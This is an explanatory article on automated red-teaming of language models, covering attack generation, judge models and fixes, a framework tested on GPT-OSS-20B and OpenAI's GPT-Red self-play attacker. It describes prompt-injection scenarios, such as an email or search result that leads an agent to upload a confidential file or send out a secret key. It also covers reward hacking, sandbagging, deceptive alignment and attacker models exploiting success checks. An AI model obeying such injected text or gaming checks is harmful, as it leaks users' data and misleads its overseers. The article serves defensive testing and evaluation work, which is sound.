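# Automated AI red-teaming: generating attacks, detecting unsafe behaviour and recommending fixes

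## The three layers and the terms used to describe them

Automated red-teaming uses software to search for inputs that make an AI system behave unsafely. The software is usually a language model, a program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text, and the system under attack is usually built on one too. The first of the three layers generates attacks, the second decides whether the resulting behaviour was unsafe, and the third recommends or applies a fix for each unsafe result. The system under attack is the *target*, and the language model that writes the attacks is the *attacker model*.

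Red-teaming means testing a system by attacking it on its owner's behalf, so that the owner can fix its weaknesses. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes it as a systematic search for vulnerabilities, limitations and potential for misuse.

### From war games to language models

The "red" in "red-teaming" comes from a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red pieces for the enemy, as Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta recount in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025). The RAND Corporation, a US research institute, used the same colours in its Cold War simulations, where red stood for the Soviet Union. Military red teams also tried to infiltrate their own side's front lines, according to *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024). Red-teaming spread to computer security in the 1980s, when the US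 National Security Agency began using red teams to assess its classified systems. In computer security, it differs from penetration testing, in which experts try to break into a particular system. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) explains that red-teaming starts from a model of the adversary and maps the weaknesses that adversary could exploit.

Language models need a different kind of test from ordinary software, partly because an attack can be a polite request in English, while an attack on ordinary software usually has to exploit some technical detail of the code. No tester can list every request a person might make. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) traces this difficulty to the flexibility that makes the models useful.

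The same input can also produce different answers on different runs. An attack prompt that fails several times may therefore succeed on the next attempt, and a single run without unsafe output is weak evidence that the system is safe.

Finally, the failure is in the system's behaviour. A chatbot can insult a customer while its code runs exactly as written. Practitioners interviewed for *Organization Matters* (2025) described searching for harmful content as a distinctive part of testing generative AI, and one compared it to content moderation. Someone therefore has to decide what counts as harm before a test can have a result.

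### The step to automation

In early work, people wrote the test cases by hand. Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model instead, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*. Their target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training), and the attacker model was Gopher too. They used a one-line prompt to ask it for a list of questions to put to someone, and sampled from it until they had half a million different questions. A smaller model, which they had trained to recognise offensive replies, scored each of the chatbot's answers and flagged 18,444 of them (3.7%).

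The researchers next tried to improve the attacker with *reinforcement learning*, a method that trains a model by rewarding desirable outputs and penalising undesirable ones. The reward rose with the estimated probability that the chatbot's answer was offensive. To keep the questions varied, the training objective also penalised the attacker for drifting from its starting point. With a weak penalty, more than 40% of the questions drew an offensive answer, but 78% of them contained the word "invisible". This is an example of *mode collapse*, in which an attacker model repeats a few successful techniques in new wording. With a stronger penalty, the questions were about as difficult and varied as those that paid human adversaries had written for an earlier dataset.

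Perez and colleagues only sketched the third layer, recommending fixes. They found that one offensive joke occurred 546 times in the chatbot's training text and suggested removing such material before training future versions. Also in 2022, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues published *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, in which they set out to discover, measure and reduce the harmful outputs of models at the AI company Anthropic. Models trained on human feedback became harder to provoke into harmful outputs as they grew larger, while the other types they tested showed no such trend.

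*Explore, Establish, Exploit* (2023) argues against the early design. A developer who already has an efficient way to recognise a failure gains little from red-teaming, because they can filter such text out of the training data or the outputs. The paper's framework therefore starts without a detector and builds one through interaction with the target.

Since then, many targets have become *agents*, systems that use tools such as email and file storage, and *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) argues that tests must now run over several turns. The attackers have changed too. The attacker in *GPT-Red* (2026) learns by playing against the models it attacks, while in *AutoRISE* (Gautam, Bahramali and Atluri, 2026) a coding agent rewrites the attack strategy itself.

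### Attacks and how to count them

A *jailbreak* is a user input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. A *prompt injection* is an instruction that overrides instructions of higher authority. It is *direct* when the user types it, for instance to get around the rules an application's developer has set. It is *indirect* when it is in material the model reads during a task, such as an email or a web page. The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but typically the victim of an indirect injection.

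*AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) describes three inputs to a model: a system prompt with the developer's standing instructions, a message from the user, and data such as documents or the results of tool calls. The model should follow the first two but not any instructions in the data. However, all three arrive as text, and models still fail to keep instructions and data apart.

The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, the share of test cases in which the attack achieved its goal. This definition leaves open, for example, how many tries each test case allows. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines an earlier comparison in which one jailbreaking method scored 89% and another 31%. For the first method, a scoring model had picked the most promising of 392 answers to each harmful request, while the second method got a single answer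 per request. If an attack has a probability *p* of success on each independent try, the probability of at least one success in *K* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*K*, which is 98% when *p* is only 1% and *K* is 392. The two published rates therefore measure different things, and the gap between them is weak evidence of which method is better.

Repeating a request many times can raise the measured success rate close to that of a sophisticated attack. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, an older open model, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its output more random. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as a success. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had reached 88%, though with a different judge. Some of the supposedly harmful requests were innocuous, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so answering them reveals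 no weakness. A success rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the requests, the number of tries and the criterion of success.

An *adaptive attack* is one that the attacker revises after seeing how the defended system responds. Damianakis and Psounis cite tests of twelve defences. The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of them, but more than 90% of adaptive attacks succeeded against most of the twelve.

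### Detecting and fixing

A *judge model* is a language model that reads a transcript, the record of what the user, the target and its tools produced, and scores whether the behaviour was unsafe. NVISO's *An introduction to automated LLM red teaming* describes a small test that used one. The test application was an assistant with tools for weather reports, documents and email, and ordinary users were allowed to use only the weather tool. The judge passed 93.33% of the test cases, but a manual check found one more successful attack, which lowered the figure to 86.66%. Those percentages are consistent with 15 test cases and two successful attacks, of which the judge caught one. A judge can therefore be right about most test cases and still miss half of the successful attacks.

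Judges can also distort comparisons. Chouldechova and colleagues construct an example in which two systems with the same true success rate of 50% score 46% and 60% with a judge that is 80% accurate on both.

*Anomaly detection* instead flags behaviour that departs from a record of normal behaviour, so it needs no list of known failures. Unusual behaviour is often harmless, so an important measure is the *false positive rate*, the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. At a rate of 1%, a detector that checks 10,000 harmless runs a day raises 100 false alarms.

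The detection layer should deliver a *finding*, which is a confirmed unsafe behaviour with the input that produced it, its severity and how often it recurs. *Remediation* is a change meant to remove the finding's cause or limit its harm, whether by retraining, a filter, narrower permissions or a redesign. In NVISO's application, the cause was the code, which did not check permissions and left the model to enforce them. A request with a plausible excuse could therefore get a document released. Adding a permission check to the code would address this cause directly, unlike further training of the model.

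*Adversarial training* trains a model on attacks so that it learns to resist them. It is the form of remediation, the third layer, most closely tied to automated attacks, because its training data comes from the attacks generated in the first layer. *PIPETTE* (2026) sets out the usual procedure for prompt injection. Before release, the developer runs an automated attacker against the model, collects the injections that succeed, and updates the model's weights on them until the model ignores the injected text and completes the user's task.

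### One finding from start to finish

To see how the layers connect, suppose a company wants to test an assistant that reads its employees' email and can upload files. The attacker model gets a scenario in which an employee asks for a summary of the morning's messages, and the attack succeeds if a confidential file leaves the company. It writes 40 emails, each with a hidden instruction, and the test software runs the assistant ten times on each. In four of the ten runs on one email, the assistant writes the summary and also uploads a confidential file to an outside address.

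The generation layer outputs complete transcripts: the request, the email, each tool call and the final reply. The attack text alone would not be enough, because the summary the employee sees looks normal and only the tool calls show the upload.

A judge model reads the transcripts and marks the four runs as unsafe, since nobody asked for an upload. An anomaly detector might also flag them because earlier summaries never involved the upload tool. A reviewer checks whether the file left the test environment, since a model's output may describe an action that never happened. The detection layer then passes on a finding that lists the email, the unauthorised upload, its high severity and its rate of four runs in ten.

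The remediation layer has to identify why the upload happened. It recommends adversarial training on this email and close variants. After retraining, the company runs the original email ten more times and sees no upload. If the failure rate were still 40%, the probability of ten clean runs would be 0.6^10, or about 0.6%, so the training almost certainly had some effect. But a remaining failure rate of 5% would still produce ten clean runs about 60% of the time, so the retest needs more runs. It also needs new attacks. The attacker model writes another set of emails, and one with a differently constructed instruction causes an upload in two runs out of ten.

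This goes back through the layers as a new finding. The second recommendation is a different kind of fix, which requires the application to ask the employee before it sends a file to an unfamiliar address. The email may still mislead the model, but the confirmation step limits the harm. The company also has to check that legitimate uploads still work. Majumdar and colleagues call for the same sequence of tracking, ranking, fixing and verifying, including a check that the fix causes no new problems. They argue that red-teaming is performative without this sequence.

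### How losses add up

Suppose that 100 techniques work against a target. If generation finds 60% of them, detection recognises 80% of those and the fixes hold for 70%, the share of weaknesses that the process closes is

0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.336, or about 34%.

The owner's records list 48 findings, of which about 34 are closed, a repair rate of 70%. This looks better than the overall total of about 34% because the records omit the 40 techniques that generation missed and the 12 that detection passed as safe. Perfecting a single layer would not solve the problem, since the total would rise only to 42% with perfect detection, 48% with perfect fixes or 56% with perfect generation.

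These figures are illustrative, and the first is especially hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of the techniques that work. As a substitute, Damianakis and Psounis take a published catalogue of 34 injection techniques and count the share with which an attacker succeeds at least once. Against one open model, their attacker succeeded with over 90% of the techniques, while none of the other attackers they ran exceeded 65%. Each of the others therefore missed more than a quarter of the catalogued techniques that work on that model. The measure is harder to interpret on a more robust target, since a low share can mean a weak attacker or a strong defence.

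Multiplying the three rates is exact when each rate applies to the cases that the previous layer passed on. In practice the rates tend to come from separate tests, so multiplying them assumes that the layers err independently, which there are reasons to doubt. An attacker model trained on rewards from a faulty judge may learn to produce cases that the judge misclassifies. An attacker that relies on a few techniques gives adversarial training little variety to learn from, so a gap in the first layer can cause a fix to fail in the third. Seven cases from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on how strong these dependencies are.

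## A full pipeline tested on GPT-OSS-20B

The first case covers all three layers in one system. *Automated Red-Teaming Framework for Large Language Model Security Assessment* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes software that generates attacks, scores the target's answers with a three-level detector, and replays confirmed attacks against several defences. The main target is GPT-OSS-20B, an open model with about 20 billion parameters that OpenAI released in 2025. Wei, Hu and colleagues posted the preprint in December 2025 and later revised it and renamed it *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models*.

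The system looks for six kinds of failure:

- *Reward hacking* is output that satisfies a measure of success without doing the task.
- *Deceptive alignment* covers signs of concealed objectives or strategic deception.
- *Data exfiltration* is the disclosure of private or restricted information.
- *Sandbagging* is deliberate underperformance.
- *Inappropriate tool use* goes beyond what the model has permission to do.
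- *Chain-of-thought manipulation* exploits the reasoning that a model writes out on its way to an answer, and produces reasoning that looks plausible but is unsound.

### The search and its limits

Wei and colleagues treat red-teaming as an optimisation problem. From all possible prompts, the software has to find a set *A* that draws as much unsafe behaviour as possible from the target. The detector gives each answer a score between 0 and 1 in each of the six categories. If *V*ⱼ(*p*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ) is the score in category *j* for the answer *r*ᵢ to prompt *p*ᵢ, and *w*ⱼ is the importance of that category, the search maximises

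Σᵢ Σⱼ *w*ⱼ *V*ⱼ(*p*ᵢ, *r*ᵢ)

where the six weights add up to 1. The set also has to respect three limits:

- **Size:** it contains at most 1,000 prompts.
- **Diversity:** a measure of how much the prompts differ in meaning, syntax or logic must reach 0.7.
- **Coverage:** the share of categories in which at least one prompt scores above the detection threshold must reach 0.8.

The limits are needed because the sum alone rewards repetition. Suppose every category has a weight of 1/6. An attack that scores 0.9 in one category and 0 in the others adds 0.15 to the sum. Twenty rewordings of that attack add 3.0, while six equally strong attacks, one per category, add only 0.9. Without limits, the search would therefore tend towards mode collapse, producing many attacks that reveal the same weakness.

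The coverage minimum of 0.8 requires five of the six categories, since four give 0.67 and five give 0.83. This assumes that the target fails in at least five. If a model had no weakness in two categories, the search could meet the minimum only through the detector's mistakes.

### From seed prompts to attacks

The search starts from *seed prompts*, which the researchers collected from sources such as vulnerability databases and academic papers, choosing them to cover all six categories. A language model then receives a separate instruction for each category, so the first batch contains attempts at every kind of failure. Each instruction describes the context, the failure to provoke and the need for realism, but leaves the wording to the model.

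The software improves this batch over several rounds by producing variants and keeping the better ones, as in an evolutionary algorithm. It uses four kinds of mutation. Suppose a prompt asks for a program and mentions the tests it must pass, to see whether the model writes code that games them. A *lexical* mutation swaps words for synonyms. A *syntactic* mutation changes the sentence structure, for example from a command to a question. A *contextual* mutation moves the request to another setting, such as a school exercise instead of a job. A *targeted adversarial* mutation strengthens whatever provokes the failure, here the emphasis on passing the tests.

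A language model writes the variants and must preserve the original prompt's purpose. The software keeps a variant if it raises the detector's score or adds something new to the set. The search stops when it has used up its budget or further rounds add little coverage.

Other researchers doubt that this is a good way to get variety. Diao, Mou and colleagues (2025) argue in *AutoRed* that seeds restrict the range of meanings in the resulting attacks. Their system writes attacks without seeds, from the perspective of different personas, and then revises the weak ones. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) object in *STAR* to searching in text at all, because most methods that do so produce prompts with similar meanings. They look for strategies in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.

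In tests by Wei and colleagues, the full system found 47 vulnerabilities, but only 35 with random seeds and 31 when the researchers skipped the filtering and quality control of seeds. Oddly, unfiltered seeds did worse than random ones. Good seeds clearly help this system, but the tests don't measure how well a system designed to work without seeds would do.

The objection in *STAR* applies to all four mutations, since they all rewrite text. The diversity limit is meant to compensate, but how well it does so depends on how diversity is measured. Ten rewordings of one trick can score as diverse on a measure that is sensitive to wording, which is a reason to measure diversity by technique, as *PIPETTE* does.

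### Three levels of detection

The first level of the detector searches an answer for keywords and text patterns typical of a category. Its score is 1 if it finds a match and 0 if it doesn't.

The second level converts the answer into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with stored examples of known failures. The score is the similarity to the closest example. This level can catch a failure that contains none of the keywords, but only if it resembles a stored example.

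The third level measures unusual length, hedging, evasive language and inconsistency across related prompts. It compares these behavioural features with statistics from harmless conversations, much as anomaly detection does.

The final score in each category is a weighted sum,

*V* = α₁*L*₁ + α₂*L*₂ + α₃*L*₃

where *L*₁, *L*₂ and *L*₃ are the scores from the three levels and the weights α add up to 1. The researchers chose the weights to maximise the F1 score, which balances the share of flags that are correct against the share of failures that the detector catches. They set the threshold for each category in a similar way, with 500 labelled pairs of prompts and answers.

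Suppose the weights are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.7. An answer that contains a keyword, has a similarity of 0.8 to a known failure and scores 0.5 for behaviour gets 0.3 + 0.32 + 0.15 = 0.77, so the detector flags it. If the model expresses the same failure without the keyword, the total falls to 0.47 and the detector treats the answer as safe. With these weights, no answer without a keyword can exceed 0.7, however closely it resembles a known failure. The second level can therefore make up for gaps in the keyword list only if the weight on keywords is small enough.

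According to Wei and colleagues, similarity matters most for subtle failures such as deceptive alignment, and behavioural signals for sandbagging and evasion. Keywords work well for explicit data exfiltration and tool misuse. Behavioural signals are the hardest to interpret because a model should hedge when it is unsure, and an evasive answer may be a clumsy but appropriate refusal.

### A single number for severity

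After experts have confirmed a vulnerability, annotators give it four scores from 1 to 10. Severity (*S*) is the harm it could do, and breadth (*B*) is how easily similar prompts trigger it. Novelty (*N*) is how far it departs from published failures, and reproducibility (*R*) is how consistently it recurs. The composite score is

*F* = 0.4*S* + 0.2*B* + 0.2*N* + 0.2*R*

A vulnerability with scores of 9, 6, 5 and 8 gets a total of 3.6 + 1.2 + 1.0 + 1.6 = 7.4, which is above the high-severity threshold of 7.0. Of the 47 vulnerabilities, 21 (44.7%) were high-severity.

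The label is misleading because 60% of the weight is on factors other than harm. A vulnerability that scores 5 for severity and 9 for everything else also gets 7.4. If the first vulnerability became widely known and its novelty fell from 5 to 1, its composite score would drop to 6.6 and it would no longer count as high-severity. The harm would be the same, and the risk to the system's owner would probably be greater because more people would know how to exploit the vulnerability.

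Novelty helps a researcher judge whether a method finds anything new, but an owner deciding what to fix first would do better to leave it out of the ranking. If novelty's weight were moved to severity, the first vulnerability would score 0.6 × 9 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.2 × 8 = 8.2, whether or not anyone had published it.

### Results

Wei and colleagues compared their system with four alternatives on GPT-OSS-20B: testing by three AI safety experts who followed a structured protocol, random prompts, jailbreak templates from public collections, and AdvPrompter, an earlier automated method. All had the same query budget, so none gained an advantage by sending more prompts. The table gives the number of validated vulnerabilities each found.

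| Category | Experts | Random | Templates | AdvPrompter | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| Deceptive alignment | 4 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Data exfiltration | 2 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| Sandbagging | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Inappropriate tool use | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| Chain-of-thought manipulation | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| **Total** | **12** | **5** | **18** | **23** | **47** |

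The full system found 3.9 times as many vulnerabilities as the experts, and its detector was 89% accurate. But the experts are a weak baseline, since public templates also beat them. The comparison with AdvPrompter, which found about half as many vulnerabilities as the full system, is more informative. The system's coverage is less distinctive than the number of vulnerabilities it found, because AdvPrompter and the templates also found failures in all six categories.

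The researchers repeated their runs and found statistically significant differences from every alternative (p < 0.001), so chance is unlikely to explain the results, at least on this model. They ran supplementary tests on Llama 2 13B and Claude 2, both from 2023, and report that the trends are not unique to one model. They acknowledge that broader claims would need systematic tests on other models and on agents.

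Its cost estimate is about $12.50 per vulnerability, based on API use and computation. This estimate seems to exclude the time of the experts who confirm and score each finding, which could easily cost more than the computation.

### What the limits contribute

The researchers also removed or relaxed the limits one at a time:

| Change to the limits | Vulnerabilities | Categories | Novel |
|---|---|---|---|
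| None | 47 | 6 | 12 |
| Diversity minimum lowered to 0.4 | 43 | 5 | 9 |
| No diversity minimum | 39 | 4 | 6 |
| Coverage minimum lowered to 0.5 | 46 | 4 | 11 |
| No coverage minimum | 44 | 2 | 10 |
| Size limit doubled to 2,000 | 49 | 6 | 12 |
| No size limit | 52 | 6 | 13 |

Without the coverage rule, the system still found 44 vulnerabilities, but all of them were in two of the six categories. An owner who looked only at the total would hardly notice the change.

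Removing the diversity limit lowered both the total number of vulnerabilities and their variety, even though removing a limit can't lower the highest achievable sum of detector scores. The table counts distinct vulnerabilities that experts have validated, so a search can reach a high sum of detector scores but find few of these. The search also isn't guaranteed to find the best set, and a diversity rule may stop it from concentrating on variants of an early success.

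In *Jailbreak-Zero*, Hu, Aggarwal and colleagues report trade-offs between semantic diversity, risk coverage and fidelity, which they treat as separate objectives. Wei and colleagues' results show no such trade-off between diversity and discoveries, as stricter diversity limits gave better results throughout. However, they tested no diversity minimum above 0.7, so a trade-off might begin above that.

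The count of 47 is also probably far from complete. The full system found 21 vulnerabilities in its two most productive categories. The run without a coverage rule found 44 in two categories, so the full system missed at least 23 of them. Together, the two runs found at least 70 distinct vulnerabilities, if the researchers counted them in the same way.

This is hard to reconcile with the run that had no size limit. Its reported efficiency implies that it used about 4,700 prompts, yet it found only five more vulnerabilities than the full system. If a search with 1,000 prompts could find at least 23 others, several thousand extra prompts should have found more of them. One possible explanation is that the researchers counted similar failures as separate more readily in some runs than in others. Another is that the coverage rule keeps steering the search away from its most productive categories.

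### Conflicting figures for the components

The evidence for individual components is weaker still. Wei and colleagues tested them in two ways. In one series they built the system up from keyword rules, adding a component at a time. In the other they started with the full system and removed one component at a time. Several rows don't fit together:

| Configuration | Vulnerabilities | Categories | Novel | Accuracy |
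|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 47 | 6 | 12 | 0.89 |
| Built up as far as semantic detection, before mutation | 42 | 6 | 11 | 0.76 |
| Full system without mutation | 35 | 5 | 7 | 0.88 |
| Full system without semantic detection | 42 | 5 | 11 | 0.76 |
| Keyword rules and basic seeds only | 28 | 4 | 6 | 0.87 |
| Full system without seeds | 28 | 4 | 6 | 0.87 |

The second level, semantic detection, compares answers with known failures. Accuracy falls from 0.88 to 0.76 when the researchers add it in the first series, and from 0.89 to 0.76 when they remove it in the second. The paper attributes the first drop to a trade-off between catching more failures and raising more false alarms, and takes the second as proof that keyword rules are not enough. Either explanation is reasonable on its own, but together they leave the effect of semantic detection on accuracy unclear.

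Going by their labels, the second and third rows describe the same system, with every component except mutation, yet one found 42 vulnerabilities and the other 35. The last two rows have identical figures, even though one system has little besides seeds and the other lacks only seeds. A mix-up of rows between the two series could explain much of this. Until someone resolves it, the component tests can't show how much each part contributes.

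Accuracy is also hard to compare between these configurations. In the first series, adding mutation raised accuracy from 0.76 to 0.89, but mutation changes only the attacks, so the detector may have received easier cases. The configuration with keyword rules alone had the highest accuracy, 0.92, and found the fewest vulnerabilities, 22. A detector can score well if the attacks are so crude that their results are obvious.

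### One detector for search and scoring

The more fundamental problem is that the detector's scores determine both which attacks survive each round and which answers count as candidate vulnerabilities at the end.

A detector that makes few mistakes on ordinary conversations can make many on prompts that a search has selected for high scores. If the detector scores a harmless answer too highly because it is long and full of hedges, the software keeps the prompt and produces variants of it, which tend to draw similar answers and similar scores. The error therefore multiplies over the rounds. The 500 labelled pairs used for calibration don't rule this out unless they resemble the prompts that the search ends up with.

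Even without this effect, 89% accuracy would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 50 out of 1,000 answers are unsafe and that the detector correctly classifies 89% of both the unsafe and the safe answers. It would flag about 45 unsafe answers and 105 safe ones, so about 70% of its flags would be wrong. Expert validation is therefore essential, and the total of 47 is much more credible because experts confirmed those cases.

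However, the experts checked only a sample of the cases that the detector had flagged. Such a sample shows what share of flags are wrong (70% in the example), but not the false positive rate (11%) or how many unsafe answers the detector passed as safe.

Those missed failures also affect the search. If an attack succeeds but the answer gets a low score, the software may discard the prompt and never develop it further. A whole family of attacks can disappear this way before an expert sees any of them, so the losses in generation and detection are not independent. Tracking coverage does not prevent this, because the same detector determines whether the search has covered a category.

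The detector's double role could also bias the comparison between methods. The full system develops its prompts with the detector's feedback, so if the same detector also selected the other methods' candidates for expert review, the comparison would tend to favour the full system. Expert review would remove false alarms but wouldn't restore failures that AdvPrompter or the human testers had triggered and the detector had missed.

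*AutoRed*, by Diao and colleagues, adds another filter of this kind, a verifier that estimates how harmful a prompt is without sending it to the target. This saves queries, but the verifier may reject attacks that look harmless even though they would have worked.

A simple remedy is to use one detector to guide the search and a different one, or experts who don't see the first detector's scores, to grade the results. Experts should also read a random sample of the answers that the first detector rejected. If they found 4 unsafe answers in a sample of 200, about 2% of all rejected answers would be unsafe, or around 200 missed failures in 10,000. Wei and colleagues advise readers to treat the detector's scores as signals for an audit rather than as the truth.

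### What the categories measure

Expert validation also depends on the definitions the experts apply, some of which are broad. Data exfiltration, for example, includes fabricating sensitive information as well as disclosing it. If a model invents a customer record with a realistic name and address, nobody's data has leaked. The answer may still be undesirable, for instance because someone could mistake the record for a real one. But a real leak calls for changes to the training data or access permissions, and these would not stop a model from inventing records.

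Deceptive alignment, which usually means that a model behaves well in training to hide other goals, is harder to identify. The detector and the experts see only transcripts, where they look for signs such as misleading statements or behaviour that changes when the model appears to be unobserved. A model can also write about secret goals because the prompt suggests a story in which an AI has them. Stronger evidence would come from giving the model the same task many times, with and without apparent oversight, and checking whether its actions differ consistently.

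Sandbagging is similarly ambiguous, because a weak answer is deliberate underperformance only if the model could have done better. A tester therefore needs separate evidence of what the model can do. For tool use, the definition includes unprompted suggestions as well as actual misuse, although suggesting opening a restricted file is much less serious than opening it. The paper leaves tests of longer sequences of tool actions to future work.

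These doubts matter more for interpreting the total than for ranking the methods. Without data exfiltration and deceptive alignment, the full system found 29 vulnerabilities, AdvPrompter 13 and the experts 6, so the full system's lead over both is slightly larger than before. The doubts do make it less certain how many of the 47 vulnerabilities would be worth an engineer's time.

### Replaying the attacks against defences

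In the last stage, Wei and colleagues took the attacks that scored above 0.75 on the detector and that experts had independently confirmed, and replayed them against four types of defence. Input filters block suspicious prompts, output monitoring checks the answers, adversarial training hardens the model itself, and access control limits what the surrounding system allows. They also tested two combinations of defences. They measured the share of attacks each defence blocked, the delay and computation it added, its false positives and its cost-effectiveness. The combinations blocked more attacks but added substantial overhead.

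The selection of attacks may favour some of the defences. Keywords, known examples and behavioural statistics easily identify the answers that score above 0.75, so output monitoring that relies on similar signals should do well on them. Failures that are hard to recognise are less likely to be in the replay, so weak detection can make a fix look better than it is.

An overall blocking rate also combines failures that need different treatment. Access control can stop a model from using a forbidden tool, but it can't prevent unsound reasoning. An output monitor might block a deliberately poor answer, but the user would still not have a good one. The owner of an assistant with access to files needs to know the blocking rate for tool-use failures, and a defence that blocks more of these could be the better choice even if its overall rate is lower.

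Most importantly, the replay uses fixed attacks. The search developed them against a model without these defences, so they are not adapted to a filter or a monitor. The earlier example of twelve defences shows how misleading results from fixed attacks can be. Wei and colleagues already have the software for a harder test, which would treat each defended system as a new target and rerun the whole search so that the mutations could adapt to the defence.

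## GPT-Red: an attacker trained against the models it attacks

Wei and colleagues replayed attacks from a finished search, so the attacks could no longer adapt. OpenAI's GPT-Red attacks models that change in response to its attacks. OpenAI announced it on 15 July 2026 and described it in more detail in a preprint, *GPT-Red*. GPT-Red is a language model that specialises in direct and indirect prompt injection, with some training on jailbreaks. OpenAI uses it to test new models and to produce attacks for their training, and keeps it internal.

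OpenAI trained GPT-Red through *self-play*, in which the attacker and its targets, which OpenAI calls *defenders*, train at the same time and improve by competing. Once the defenders learn to resist an attack, it stops earning rewards and the attacker has to find another. GPT-Red started from the weights of GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training used about as much computation as the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI's researchers describe GPT-Red's training run as the largest documented for safety.

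### One round of self-play

Many of the training tasks are ones that OpenAI already used to teach its models skills such as web research and programming. The researchers turned them into security tests by letting the attacker change something the defender reads. Suppose an agent has to compare suppliers' prices online and also has access to a secret key for a company account. A round then goes as follows:

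1. The software picks a task, with its files and conversation, and one of the defenders.
2. It picks the place for the attack, here the text of one search result, and a goal, here to make the agent send the key to an outside address. GPT-Red also receives some information about the task, such as the user's last message.
3. GPT-Red writes an attack and tries it on the defender. It sees how the defender responds, revises the text and tries again until it is ready to submit or runs out of time. The software discards these trials.
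4. The software checks whether the final attack is valid. If it isn't, GPT-Red gets a reward of zero.
5. The software inserts a valid attack into the search result, and the defender continues its task from there.
6. The software checks whether the key left and whether the defender finished the price comparison. GPT-Red earns a reward if the key left. The defender earns one for keeping the key and finishing the comparison.
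7. Reinforcement learning updates both models.

Only the final run counts, so reliable attacks receive more reward. An attack that works 5% of the time has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 trials, but it would receive the reward in only 5% of final runs.

The two rewards are not exact opposites, because the defender is also rewarded for completing the price comparison. If its reward depended only on keeping the key safe, training could produce agents that resist attacks by doing nothing useful, such as ignoring every search result.

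The trials in step 3 make a large difference. OpenAI's researchers gave an attacker model a fixed number of queries to the defender, to use either for independent attempts or for repeatedly revising an attack. Revision succeeded on more tasks, and its advantage grew with the number of queries. GPT-Red can also write code that generates and tests many variants at once. In one direct-injection task, the defender had to keep a four-digit PIN secret, and GPT-Red found it by repeatedly narrowing down the possibilities.

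### What the attacker can change

A *threat model* sets out what an attacker knows and controls. GPT-Red can change one tool response or a small number of unprivileged files. For example, it can replace one result when the agent searches the web, or alter a market report the agent has downloaded to prepare slides. It can't edit files that hold the user's standing instructions or change how the search tool works.

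GPT-Red has no access to the defender's weights and can make only a limited number of queries. After a query, it sometimes receives the full record of the defender's run, often with the probabilities the defender assigned to each piece of text. Few outside attackers would have this much information, so the test is harsher than reality in this respect. It is milder in another respect, because a real attacker could plant instructions in several places, such as an email and a web page it links to, while GPT-Red works with a single location, which the software usually chooses.

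The validity checks enforce these limits, because reinforcement learning reinforces whatever earns a reward, including cheating. If GPT-Red could rewrite the search tool's output in a form that no web page can produce, it might succeed often, but the defender would learn little about real web pages. Programs check mechanical requirements, such as a length limit or the format of a tool response, and language models check others. Jailbreaks must also pass two filters. One rejects requests that already contain the forbidden content and only ask the defender to translate or reformat it. The other rejects conversations that don't resemble a plausible user's.

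OpenAI's researchers assessed the checks only qualitatively and judged them highly effective, so the checks' error rate is unknown.

An attack can also follow all the rules but exploit the success check in step 6. In one task, the defender's instructions forbade Unicode symbols and pictograms, and an attacker model asked for a reply in Chinese. The checking program counted the reply as a violation, although few people would call it a security failure. According to OpenAI's researchers, their attacker models commonly exploit such ambiguities. A defender trained on these cases learns to satisfy the checking program, so an error in the detection layer carries over into the fix.

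### Why there are many defenders

Mode collapse was common in early experiments with a single defender, so the researchers trained GPT-Red against a population of defenders with different strengths. An attack that works on one defender may fail on another, so the attacker gets more reward if it probes each defender for its particular weaknesses.

The researchers tested this by training an early version against nine defenders that were not being trained. They then tried the attacks it had found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, so the attacker had adapted at least some of them to individual defenders, which is indirect evidence of variety. For the finished GPT-Red, the evidence that its attacks are diverse is mainly the researchers' reading of examples.

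Training the defenders alongside the attacker also helps. When only the attacker was trained, it became good at breaking the defender it had trained on but did worse on others, and was more prone to mode collapse. In self-play, later versions of the attacker did better than earlier ones against nearly all versions of the defender. The attacker's success rate fell whenever the defender learned to resist a technique and recovered when the attacker found a new one. The attacker made crude attempts to override the system prompt early in training and developed more elaborate deceptions only later.

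A further experiment tested whether self-play produces better defenders. The researchers trained a smaller GPT-5 model against three kinds of attacker: a fixed model that wrote attacks without trying them out, a fixed model that could query the defender and revise its attacks, and an attacker that learned through self-play. Training against the self-play attacker produced the fastest gains and the most robust defender on direct injections held out of training. This is the best evidence that self-play itself improves robustness. Comparisons between successive GPT releases are weaker evidence because many other things change too.

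### Three tests of the attacker

The largest test used scenarios from a late-2025 public competition in indirect prompt injection. OpenAI rebuilt the scenarios internally, removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write new ones against GPT-5.1. The scenarios and goals differed from those in GPT-Red's training. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios, compared with 13% for human red-teamers, according to OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-Red*.

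Part of this difference comes from access to the defender. GPT-5.5, which has no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without testing it. It did much better when it could query the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. A comparison of skill alone would give humans and models the same number of queries and the same view of the defender's responses.

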